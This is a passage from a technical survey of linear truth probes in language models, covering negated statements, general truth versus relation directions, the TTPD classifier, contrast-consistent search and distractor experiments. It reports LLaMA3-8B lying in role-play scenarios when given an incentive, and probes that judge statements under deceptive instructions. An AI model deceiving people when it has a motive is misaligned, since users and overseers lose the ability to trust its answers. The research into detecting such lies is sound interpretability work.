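The balanced probe should do slightly worse than the confounded one on affirmative statements. If u and v are at right angles, a probe fitted to affirmative statements separates true from false ones by a distance proportional to √(|u|² + |v|²), because both signals help, while a probe along u alone separates them by a distance proportional to |u|. Someone who scores only affirmative statements therefore has no reason to remove the relation. Higher accuracy also did not always come with a direction that was better at changing the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposites improved the direction in this way for the cities but not for the number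 comparisons.

### Construction traps

A probe can exploit any word that appears more often with one truth value than the other. China has many large cities, so many of the true statements about large cities end in "China". Suppose 20% of the true statements do, and the false statements draw evenly on 50 countries. Only about 2% of the false statements would then end in "China", and a statement ending in "China" would be true about ten times out of eleven. Marks and Tegmark reduced this imbalance by drawing each false country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements. The match cannot be perfect, because a false statement about a Chinese city never ends in "China". In this example, about 55% of the statements ending in "China" would still be true.

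Adding the negation of every statement pairs each sentence with one that has the same city and country but the opposite truth value, so no city or country name predicts truth across the combined set.

**Random splits.** These twins cause trouble when an experimenter divides the statements at random into training and test sets. Suppose 100 statements end in "India" and exactly 50 are true. A random 80/20 split might put 44 true ones among the 80 training statements (55%) and leave 6 among the 20 held out (30%). A probe that learns from this slight lean to call India statements true will get only 30% of the held-out ones right. In any 80/20 split of a balanced set, a lean in the training set produces an opposite lean four times as large in the test set.

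City names can distort test accuracy more, since each one appears in one true and one false statement in the cities set. For about 80% of test statements, the other statement about the same city is in the training set with the opposite label. A probe that only memorised the names would therefore be right on about 10% of test statements. Memorising them is easy, because LLaMA3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the set has 1,496 statements, and a linear probe can usually fit any labels when it has more weights than examples.

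A score well below chance can thus arise even when the activations contain nothing about truth. A relation probe also scores near 0 on negated statements. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to keep all forms of a fact on the same side of the split. Vicidomini never separates a pair, and Bürger and colleagues hold out a whole topic with its negations. Sampling both sets with replacement from the full collection also breaks the forced opposition, but it lets some statements appear in both.

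On small datasets, trying every layer and reporting the best also inflates the score. Vicidomini estimated this effect on 45 pairs of common facts by rerunning the whole procedure 200 times with the true and false labels randomly swapped within pairs. The best layer still had an average AUROC of 0.588, where chance is 0.5, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the negated test statements cover the same facts as the affirmative training statements. A probe that has memorised that "Paris" with "France" means true will also score "Paris is not in France" as true. Memorised facts therefore lower the score on negated statements, and part of the failure on Llama-2-7B may come from memorisation and not from how the model represents truth. In the study's test on conjunctions and disjunctions, memorised facts raise the score. The training data covered every fact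 in those test sentences, so success is weaker evidence than it would be with new facts.

**The last token.** Without the final full stop, Vicidomini found a slight separation at layer 0, with an average AUROC of 0.534 over six models (range 0.480 to 0.549). Leaving out the full stop had a larger effect on how much a full linear probe gains over a single direction taken from the differences within pairs. The gain averaged 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it. The results without the full stop would have suggested that truth lies along one direction in every model, when much of the signal was the identity of the last word.

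Adding a full stop doesn't guarantee a uniform ending either. In *Companies true false*, a public copy of Azaria and Mitchell's company statements, some sentences end in two full stops and others in one. The double full stops seem to occur mostly in sentences about what a company "engages in". Since a double full stop can be a single token, a probe that reads the last token may pick up the sentence template as well as truth.

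### Harder forms of negation

The English negated statements in the six topics each contain a single added "not", and all except the facts follow a fixed template. A truth probe should also handle other ways of reversing a statement, but there is little evidence on these.

Antonyms have the best coverage, because "smaller" reverses "larger" without any "not". If a model treated "smaller" as a hidden negation, true and false statements would separate in opposite orders along the relation direction in larger_than and smaller_than. Bürger and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B they separate along the general truth direction but not the relation direction. A classifier based on the general direction, trained on affirmative and negated statements from the six topics, got 98% of larger_than and 99% of smaller_than right. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, and its results varied widely between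 training samples. Bürger and colleagues conclude that the model does not always sort statements into affirmative and negated.

However, this is one pair of antonyms about numbers, and the same two sets separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B. FLEED may also include antonyms, because one of the strategies Ying and colleagues gave Gemini was to replace a key term with its opposite, but these sentences are always false. A proper test would combine antonyms with "not" across many predicates, as in "Ice is cold", "Ice is hot", "Ice is not cold" and "Ice is not hot", which none of the sets above does.

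None of them contains systematic double negation either. With k negations, τ = r·(−1)^k, so "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" is true, like the plain statement. In the existing sets k is 0 or 1, so a probe cannot show whether the model tracks the presence of "not" or the number of negations. Sentences with k = 2 would distinguish the two. A failure on these sentences would be hard to interpret without first asking the model whether they are true, since a small model may not be able to work that out. Vicidomini recommends such a check before any study of activations, after finding in an informal trial that a 1.5B model could not complete simple syllogisms with invented words.

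The phrase "it is not the case that" is also missing, although the conjunctions begin with "It is the case both that". Ying and colleagues considered the phrase but chose more natural and varied wording instead. It would be a useful control because it puts the negation before the subject and leaves the original statement unchanged, including its final words.

Richer collections of negated sentences exist outside truth probing. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) covers several kinds of negation and several relations, with and without distracting content. It tested models' answers and found that the models relied on superficial cues that did not carry over from one kind of negative sentence to another. Kassner and Schütze's negated fill-in sentences are another candidate. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), they insert "not" into facts from LAMA, a collection that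 covers many relations. One example is "Einstein was not born in" followed by a blank. Filling the blank with the original answer would give a false negated statement, and filling it with a wrong answer would give a true one. Filling in the unnegated versions the same way would supply the other two cells.

The largest gap is in false statements whose terms are strongly associated, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The city sets contain few of these. TruthfulQA, a question set whose wrong answers are often popular misconceptions, comes closer. Vicidomini's single direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.656 on TruthfulQA and 0.795 on CounterFact. But the misconceptions differ from the city statements in many other ways, and some of the answers, such as which countries work longer hours than Mexico, can change from year to year.

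A cleaner dataset would hold association roughly constant. For each country, it would take the capital and another famous city, use the predicate "is the capital of", and add the negation of every statement. An association probe would then score about 50% on both affirmative and negated statements. A relation probe would do well on the affirmative statements but label the negated ones backwards, and a truth probe would do well on both. None of the datasets in the table has this design.

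## A general truth direction and a relation direction

Marks and Tegmark's conjecture requires two signals in the same activation, one for truth and one for something that matches truth only in sentences without "not". Bürger and colleagues made this picture precise enough to fit to data. For a statement in dataset i, their model is

a ≈ μ_i + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here a is the activation over the statement's last token and μ_i is the average activation of dataset i. Affirmative and negated statements are in separate datasets, so the cities and negated cities datasets have their own averages. The formula adds the general truth direction t_G to μ_i for true statements and subtracts it for false ones. It also adds a second direction, t_P, for true affirmative and false negated statements, and subtracts it for the other two kinds. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G and t_P are 4,096-dimensional vectors, and their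 magnitudes matter as much as their directions.

To fit the model, Bürger and colleagues subtract each dataset's average from its activations. They choose the t_G and t_P that minimise the squared distance between the real activations and the predicted ones, summed over all statements. This is ordinary least squares and has an exact solution. They use the same number of statements from each dataset so that the 1,496 city statements don't outweigh the 164 about animals.

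The solution is simple when the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and half of each kind are true. Write ã for an activation minus its dataset's average. Then

t_G = mean(τ·ã) and t_P = mean(τ·p·ã).

When the data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_G is half the mass-mean direction, which is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. With 80% affirmative and 20% negated statements, the label τ·p averages +0.6 among the true statements and −0.6 among the false ones, so a mass-mean probe points along t_G + 0.6·t_P. Least squares removes the t_P component from the estimate of t_G by fitting both directions at once, provided the training set contains some negated statements.

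### What the second direction carries

For simple statements τ·p = r, so the last term of the model is r·t_P:

a ≈ μ_i + τ·t_G + r·t_P.

This follows from the definitions of the labels. The formula for t_P becomes mean(r·ã), which is half the difference between the mean activation for statements whose relation holds and the mean activation for those whose relation doesn't. A mass-mean probe trained on a balanced set labelled by the relation would recover this direction. The direction t_P corresponds to v in the earlier algebra, and t_G corresponds to u.

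Bürger and colleagues accurately call t_P the "polarity-sensitive truth direction". Some later papers shorten this to "polarity direction", which means something different. A polarity direction would put "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" on one side and their negations on the other, whereas t_P puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" on the same side. Their model of the activations has no separate term for polarity because the dataset averages already include it. For example, the average for negated city statements includes whatever the word "not" contributes to all of them, so subtracting that average removes it.

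In the 2×2 design, each of the three directions is a signed sum of the average activations for the four kinds of statement, divided by four. Each row of this table gives the signs for the direction named at its start.

| Direction | True affirmative | False affirmative | False negated | True negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General truth, t_G | + | − | − | + |
| Relation, t_P | + | − | + | − |
| Polarity | + | + | − | − |

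An experimenter building these sentences controls two things, whether the country is right and whether the sentence contains "not". In the language of experimental design, the relation row and the polarity row are therefore the main effects, and the truth row is their interaction. Regrouping the truth row makes clear what the interaction measures:

4·t_G = (true affirmative − false affirmative) − (false negated − true negated).

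The first bracket is the change in the activation when the right country replaces a wrong one in an affirmative sentence. The second is the change from the same replacement in a negated sentence. If a model represented the relation and the "not" separately, without combining them, the two changes would be equal and t_G would be zero. A non-zero t_G means that the effect of the replacement depends on whether the sentence is negated.

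For a single topic, though, the equation always fits the averages exactly, because it describes four average activations with four free vectors (two dataset averages plus t_G and t_P). The model is testable only in its predictions that individual statements separate along t_G and that the same two directions fit every topic.

The clearest evidence that t_P and the polarity direction are distinct comes from Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They reformulated contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that Levinstein and Herrmann had tried, as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and returns a ranked list of directions. They applied it to all four forms of the city statements in Llama-2-7B, looking for directions along which the forms lie far apart but cancel when added together. On held-out cities, the first direction separated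 true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the unnegated proposition was true, which is the relation label. The third separated affirmative from negated statements. The method guarantees that the three directions are at right angles, so the finding is that each lined up with one of the three labels. However, Schouten and Bloem ran this test on a single topic.

Calling t_P the polarity direction has led to wrong conclusions. Early probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct capture the relation, or the association that goes with it in city statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that these probes mainly capture sentence polarity, because t_P, which they call the polarity direction, dominates in the early layers. But they trained the probe in question only on affirmative statements, which all have the same polarity, so it could not have learned to detect polarity. It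 also got an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, where a polarity probe would have got 0.5.

Vicidomini makes a similar slip in describing a useful experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experiment pooled affirmative and negated pairs, subtracted the false member of each pair from the true one, and computed the direction that accounts for most of these differences, without using polarity labels. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) Vicidomini describes this as recovering the polarity direction without supervision, but polarity cancels in every difference because both members of a pair have the same polarity. An affirmative pair leaves 2(t_G + t_P) and a negated pair leaves 2(t_G − t_P). Because the method ignores the sign of each difference,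 it returns whichever of t_G and t_P is longer, provided that they are roughly at right angles. The experiment therefore shows that the relation signal (t_P) was larger than the truth signal (t_G) at the layer tested in this model.

### Why a probe fitted to affirmative statements fails

With t_G and t_P in place of u and v, the earlier algebra gives the affirmative truth direction t_A and its counterpart t_N, which points from false to true among negated statements:

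t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P.

Their dot product is again |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_G and t_P are at right angles, t_A and t_N both have length √(|t_G|² + |t_P|²), and the cosine between them is

cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

The cosine is 1 when there is no relation signal, 0 when the two signals are equally long and −1 when there is no truth signal. If t_G and t_P are not at right angles, the denominator shrinks to √((|t_G|² + |t_P|²)² − 4(t_G·t_P)²). This increases the cosine's magnitude but doesn't change its sign, which is still positive when the truth direction is longer and negative when the relation direction is longer.

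A two-dimensional example makes the consequences concrete. Let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, ρ), so that the first coordinate holds truth, the second holds the relation, and ρ is the length of t_P relative to t_G. With the dataset averages removed, "Paris is in France" lies at (1, ρ), "Paris is in Japan" at (−1, −ρ), "Paris is not in France" at (−1, ρ) and "Paris is not in Japan" at (1, −ρ). A probe fitted to the two affirmative statements uses t_A = (1, ρ) and gives these scores:

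| Statement | Truth | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | 1.25 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | −1.25 | −2 | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | −0.75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | true | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 |

The probe ranks the affirmative statements correctly in every column. It also ranks the negated statements correctly at ρ = 0.5, though by a smaller margin. At ρ = 1 the two negated statements tie, so with a little noise the probe ranks them correctly half the time. At ρ = 1.5 it ranks the false negated statement above the true one. A probe along t_G would score the four statements 1, −1, −1 and 1 in every column.

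The gap between the true and false negated statements, divided by the gap between the true and false affirmative statements, equals cos(t_A, t_N). This ratio is 0.6, 0 and about −0.38 in the three columns.

Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which corresponds to a t_P about 1.56 times as long as t_G. The axis fitted to affirmative facts inverted on the negated ones, but the general direction t_G separated the same negated facts with an AUROC of 0.954. So the activations carried the truth of negated statements, and the affirmative probe mixed it with a larger signal. The inversion was stronger than the simple example predicts. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread for both polarities, an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and a cosine of −0.415 would imply an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated ones. Vicidomini measured 0.079, which under the same assumptions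 implies that the reversed gap between true and false negated facts was about 0.68 times the affirmative gap, rather than 0.415 times. Either t_N was longer than t_A in this model, or the negated facts were less spread out along the axis than the affirmative ones.

The algebra also changes how to interpret *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which treats a probe's failure to carry over from affirmative to negated statements as a sign that the model has no consistent truth direction. A mass-mean probe fails this way whenever t_P is at least as long as t_G, however clear t_G is. Such probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, yet Schouten and Bloem found a direction in that model that separates true from false statements across both polarities. Schouten and Bloem used layer 16 and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used layer 12, which may explain part of the difference. Fitting t_G and testing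 it on a new topic would settle whether a truth direction exists.

### One pair of directions for six topics

Bürger and colleagues ran that test on the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B, at layer 12. They learned t_G and t_P from the affirmative and negated statements in five of the six topics, scored the statements in the sixth, and averaged the results over ten random training samples. Along t_G, the AUROCs were close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, they were close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected of a relation direction. When they pooled equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from all the topics, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98, whereas a relation signal alone would get 0.5.

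To see whether two directions are enough, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. To remove most variation unrelated to truth, they first subtracted each dataset's average and then averaged its true and false statements separately, leaving two points per dataset. For the six affirmative datasets, the first component accounted for about 60% of the variance in these points, and the later components for much less. When they added the negated datasets, the first two components together accounted for more than 60%. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and the second 0.97 with t_P.

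These percentages can be compared with what unrelated topics would produce. After the subtraction, the true and false averages of a balanced dataset are exact opposites, so the twelve affirmative points form six lines through the origin. If the topics had nothing in common and the lines were equally long and at right angles, each component would account for a sixth of the variance, or 17%. In the combined data, which has twelve lines, two components together would account for 17%. The actual percentages are higher, so the topics share most of their truth-related structure, but more than a third of the variance may still be specific to topics. The preparation also discards almost everything else in the activations, and the same two components account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

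Since the first component matched t_G, the truth signal was probably somewhat larger than the relation signal at this layer. Poulis and colleagues found the two about equal at layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where each explained about a third of the truth-related variance. Their relative size changes with depth.

Bürger and colleagues also tried logical conjunctions, disjunctions and the German translations, and none of these added a sizable third component. The compound sentences provide more evidence about t_G than about t_P, because a sentence joining two claims has no single relation label and the last term of the model has no obvious value for it.

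Bürger and colleagues then removed both directions by projecting the training activations onto the space orthogonal to t_G and t_P, and fitted a new truth direction to the remainder. This direction still separated true from false city statements. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth within that topic, such as something particular to cities and countries. A direction fitted to the remainder of the affirmative and negated cities failed on other topics, which supports this reading. These features are also why the training set is balanced by topic. If topic i adds its own vector f_i to the truth direction, a fit on one topic returns t_G + f_i, whereas a balanced fit on six topics returns t_G plus the average of the six f_i. That average is much smaller than a single f_i if the vectors point in unrelated directions.

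One result fits this explanation less well. When Bürger and colleagues added conjunctions to the training data, a direction fitted to the remainder did carry over to conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics. So the activations hold some further structure for compound sentences that isn't tied to a topic. The researchers consider this structure minor, since it improved classification only slightly and didn't show up as a third component. They claim only that the truth-related space is at least two-dimensional, and they accept that t_G might be a combination of other features.

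They repeated the analysis on five more models, reading each at the layer where true and false statements separated best. These were LLaMA2-13B-chat (layer 14), Mistral-7B-Instruct (layer 13), Gemma-7B-Instruct (layer 16), Gemma-2-27B-Instruct (about layer 20) and the base version of LLaMA3-8B (layer 12). All five had a similar two-dimensional space. The base model has both directions even though it has only learned to predict text, so instruction tuning is not needed to produce them.

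In the two-dimensional model, truth and falsehood are exact opposites along t_G, and the second axis carries the relation. Some readers have instead taken the two dimensions to mean that truth needs two axes. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) cite Bürger and colleagues when arguing against the assumption that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis. The two-dimensional model can't confirm that assumption either, because subtracting the average of a balanced dataset makes its true and false averages opposites by arithmetic, however the language model encodes them. Testing the assumption requires a third kind of statement, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use sentences about invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They report that language models encode a signal for these sentences distinct from the signals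 for true and for false.

### TTPD and its rivals

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on these findings and called it TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It learns in four steps from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements:

1. It learns t_G by least squares, as above.
2. It learns a polarity direction d, which points from negated to affirmative statements, by logistic regression on the polarity labels.
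3. It projects every training activation onto t_G and d, which turns 4,096 numbers into two.
4. It fits a logistic regression to these two numbers to predict the truth label.

The name TTPD has probably added to the confusion over t_P, because the "polarity direction" it refers to is d, not t_P. TTPD uses t_P only to get a clean estimate of t_G and then drops it. The second number, the projection on d, shows whether a statement is affirmative or negated, and the classifier uses it to adjust the cut-off. The adjustment is needed because the two kinds of statement lie at slightly different places along t_G, and a new statement has no dataset average to subtract.

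A linear classifier could gain little from t_P, because on a balanced set the relation helps on affirmative statements as much as it hurts on negated ones. A classifier that multiplied the relation coordinate by the polarity could use t_P, since r·p = τ. In effect, it would use t_A for affirmative statements and t_N for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues mention non-linear classifiers as a possible improvement, and note that adding t_P would allow much higher accuracy for Gemma-7B. But such a classifier would have to account for how the model represents each sentence. The number comparisons separated only along t_G, so a rule that first sorted them into affirmative and negated could misclassify them.

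They compared TTPD with logistic regression, a mass-mean probe with a fitted cut-off, and contrast-consistent search. To test on unseen topics, they held out one topic at a time, along with its negations. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over repeated training on different samples.

| Classifier | Unseen topics | Role-played replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
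| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

TTPD and logistic regression performed about equally on new topics, the CounterFact statements and the common claims. TTPD did better on conjunctions and disjunctions, and its accuracy was only a few points lower on German statements than on English ones.

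The largest differences came with the role-played replies. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues had written 26 scenarios, each in one version that gives the speaker a reason to lie and one that doesn't. In one scenario, an estate agent who must meet a sales target is selling a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B answer each of the 52 versions four times and read the activation over the last token of each reply. Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand and found 55 that were clearly truthful, 49 that were clearly lies, and 104 that were ambiguous or didn't fit the scenario. The table covers only the clearly truthful replies and the clear lies.

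Logistic regression detected only 57% of the clear lies, while TTPD detected 91%. Most of this gap comes from the direction rather than the cut-off. Clear lies and clearly truthful replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with about 0.86 along the logistic regression direction. Bürger and colleagues suggest that logistic regression does worse because it has to learn the direction and the cut-off at the same time.

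The mass-mean probe is the more informative comparison. If the training set is balanced, it uses the same direction as TTPD, and it scored within about three points of TTPD on the role-played replies. The results are therefore good evidence for training on both polarities and taking the difference of means, but weaker evidence for adding the polarity coordinate. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* left TTPD out of its main comparison partly because TTPD's outputs on yes/no reading questions looked much like those of a mass-mean probe, as we would expect from the algebra.

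Several things limit what the role-played replies can show:

- **Ambiguous replies.** On the 18 ambiguous lies, TTPD was 59% accurate, and logistic regression did slightly better with 68%.
- **Incentives.** The model mostly lied when it had a reason to, so a classifier could score well by detecting the incentive. TTPD was about 82% accurate on the honest replies given in spite of an incentive, where an incentive detector should do worse than chance, but there were only six such replies.
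- **Polarity.** The scenarios do not vary polarity while holding the facts fixed, so they cannot tell a truth signal from a relation signal. The evidence on that question comes from the negated statements.

TTPD's errors often come from a misplaced cut-off. When cities were the unseen topic, it misclassified about 200 of the 1,496 city statements, all of them false. All the true city statements scored above all the false ones along t_G (AUROC 1.0), but the boundary learned from other topics was in the wrong place. The same thing happened with the negated cities and the negated Spanish words. For the inventors, however, the direction itself failed to separate true from false, and some of the labels are doubtful. The few errors on the clear role-played replies were mostly lies that fell just on the wrong side of the boundary.

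In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used a version of TTPD with a single direction and no polarity coordinate. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively, and trained probes to predict the model's answer. When they moved from simple statements to conjunctions, disjunctions and the two open-domain sets, TTPD and logistic regression both kept some predictive power in the Llama model. In the Gemma model, TTPD's performance levelled off from about layer 21, while logistic regression's fluctuated from layer to layer. This agrees with the earlier finding that the averaged direction is more robust. But under the deceptive instruction, the label is the answer the model was told to give, not the statement's truth, so these probes measure something slightly different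 from t_G.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested how well the direction generalizes to conversations. They placed the statements of Bürger and colleagues in short exchanges in which an assistant tells a truth or a lie, and read the activations at the last token in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. A logistic regression probe trained on single statements worked well when the exchange ended with the lie but very poorly when a little more conversation followed, and TTPD failed in a similar way. The probes did this badly even though Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had centred the activations separately for each format and topic. Centring removes the cut-off problem, but they point out that nobody could do this with a single real conversation.

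Adding a fixed closing request to judge whether the conversation contained a lie improved the results a great deal. A control request to count letters also helped, but less. The truth signal may therefore be strong where the model finishes processing a claim and fade at later tokens unless the prompt makes it relevant again. All the TTPD results above come from activations at the token right at the end of the claim.

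## Labels that combine: exclusive-or directions and what they do to probes

A model has a general truth direction t_G only if it has combined two yes/no labels: whether the relation holds and whether the statement is negated. The truth of a simple statement is the exclusive or (XOR) of these labels, which is true when exactly one of them is true. The statement is true when its relation holds and it contains no "not", or when its relation fails and it contains a "not".

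A linear probe can compute some combinations of two labels but not their exclusive-or. In the table, h is 1 if the relation holds and n is 1 if the statement is negated.

| Statement | h | n | h + n | h OR n | h AND n | h XOR n (truth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France. | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
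| Paris is not in Japan. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If h and n each have a direction, a probe can add them up. A cut-off of 0.5 on the sum gives OR, and a cut-off of 1.5 gives AND. XOR would need a score that is high when the sum is 1 and low when it is 0 or 2, which no choice of weights can produce. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes that a linear classifier can produce all 16 ways of labeling the four combinations except XOR and its opposite. On XOR, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, for example by computing OR, which gives 75% accuracy on balanced data.

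A linear probe needs a third direction to read the XOR of h and n. If the activations also contain the product hn, then h + n − 2hn equals the XOR exactly. Any third quantity that is not a weighted sum of h and n plus a constant also works, because the four statements then no longer lie in one plane and a linear classifier can pick out any subset of them.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested this on artificial data. They embedded two random ±1 labels in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to detect whether the labels were equal. A linear probe got 50.1%, and a quadratic probe, which can multiply one coordinate by another, got 100%. The linear probe fell short of the 75% that is possible for a linear probe on this task because neither label on its own correlates with the target, so ordinary fitting does no better than chance.

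Only a linear probe's success on a balanced set shows that a model has combined two features, because the quadratic probe does the multiplication itself. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports an example in a small transformer whose training task required the XOR of neighbouring cells in a grid. After the first layer, probes could partly read the neighbouring cells, but their accuracy on the XOR was at chance. After the second layer, a linear probe read the XOR with 98.4% accuracy.

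### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Levinstein and Herrmann tried on their negated statements, depends on an XOR of this kind. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed it to find what a model knows when people cannot supply reliable labels. They turn each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activation over the last token of each text. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.

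They then fit a linear probe with the two-term loss that Levinstein and Herrmann later reused. The first term pushes q⁺ and q⁻, the probe's probabilities that the two texts are true, towards adding up to 1, and the second pushes the smaller of them towards 0. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would minimize the first term alone, and one that outputs 0 for everything would minimize the second alone. To answer a question, the method averages q⁺ with 1 − q⁻, and the answer is yes if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether high or low values mean "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored higher on the test questions.

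Over five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Many features other than truth satisfy the loss, although they argued that few would. Let c be +1 for a text that ends in "Yes" and −1 for one that ends in "No", and let g be +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. A text is true when g·c = +1, so c corresponds to polarity and g to the relation label. Let d be any other ±1 property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. The label d·c also takes opposite values in the two texts of a pair, so a probe that tracks it satisfies both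 terms of the loss perfectly. Truth combined with the distractor d works equally well, because (g·c)·d = (g·d)·c, and g·d is another property of the question.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes/no feature of the questions, some CCS probe with the lowest possible loss predicts that feature. They also proved that if the loss treats the two texts symmetrically, any CCS probe can become a probe for an arbitrary labelling of the questions without changing its loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise describes at least two directions that satisfy the loss.

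Subtracting the averages does not solve this problem. It removes c, but if d is balanced, d·c averages zero among the "Yes" texts and among the "No" texts, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. The theorems do not guarantee that a linear probe can express d·c, which is the XOR of the distractor and the answer. That depends on whether the model's activations contain a direction for it.

### The distractor experiments

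Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this by adding distractors to ordinary datasets. They used T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of it, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, and the contrast pair consisted of the two possible verdicts. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did well without the extra word, but their accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50% with it. Many of the CCS probes instead classified the extra word with 100% accuracy, and these probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

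In a more realistic test, the distractor was an opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", added to the prompt at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may track what Alice believes, or it may only register whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the verdict. Such a match is again an XOR (or its opposite), and a model could compute it without representing anybody's beliefs.

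In a subtler version, the final example did not include Alice's opinion. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

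Their explanation is that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. One of them, based on principal component analysis, subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. The subtraction cancels anything the two texts share, and centring has already removed c, so only products with c are left, such as g·c and d·c. The method returns the one with the longest direction. CCS agreed with this method, which ignores consistency, more often than two independent classifiers with the same accuracies would. As Farquhar and colleagues note, Scott Emmons had already pointed out that this method did 97–98% as well as CCS in the original experiments.

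Using labels avoids much of the problem, and logistic regression worked well in all of these experiments. Centring the activations separately for each combination of distractor and answer would also work, because it would remove d·c along with c, but the experimenter would have to know what the distractor was.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, a paper presented at the AAAI-26 conference, kept the CCS loss and added a check on negation. Their statements express stereotypes and denials of them, so the probe is meant to separate harmful statements from safe ones. In one dataset, the two statements in a pair differ only by the word "not". Each statement appears with "Yes" and with "No", which gives four texts per pair. One of their two new metrics, the contradiction index, is the probability that the probe accepts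 both opposing statements or rejects both:

q(safe, Yes)·q(harmful, Yes) + q(safe, No)·q(harmful, No).

The other, polar consistency, measures how far accepting a statement differs from rejecting its opposite. Low values of both are good.

The metrics have the same weakness as the loss. A probe that ignores the content and outputs 1 when a text contains both "not" and "No", or neither, would have a perfect CCS loss, a contradiction index of 0 and a polar consistency of 0. Its accuracy at separating safe from harmful statements would reveal the problem. That accuracy would be about 50%, because "not" occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. Sadiekh and colleagues require an accuracy of at least 62.5% before they interpret a layer, but computing it needs labels.

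Their control experiment is more informative. They replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" and refitted the probes on 16 models. In the larger models, the two metrics worsened by about 0.27 and 0.32. A probe that relied only on the presence of an extra word could have used "ttt" just as well, so these probes probably used the meaning of "not". Since the statements concern social attitudes, however, the result is direct evidence about harmful and safe claims and only indirect evidence about factual truth.

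### The Alice and Bob experiments

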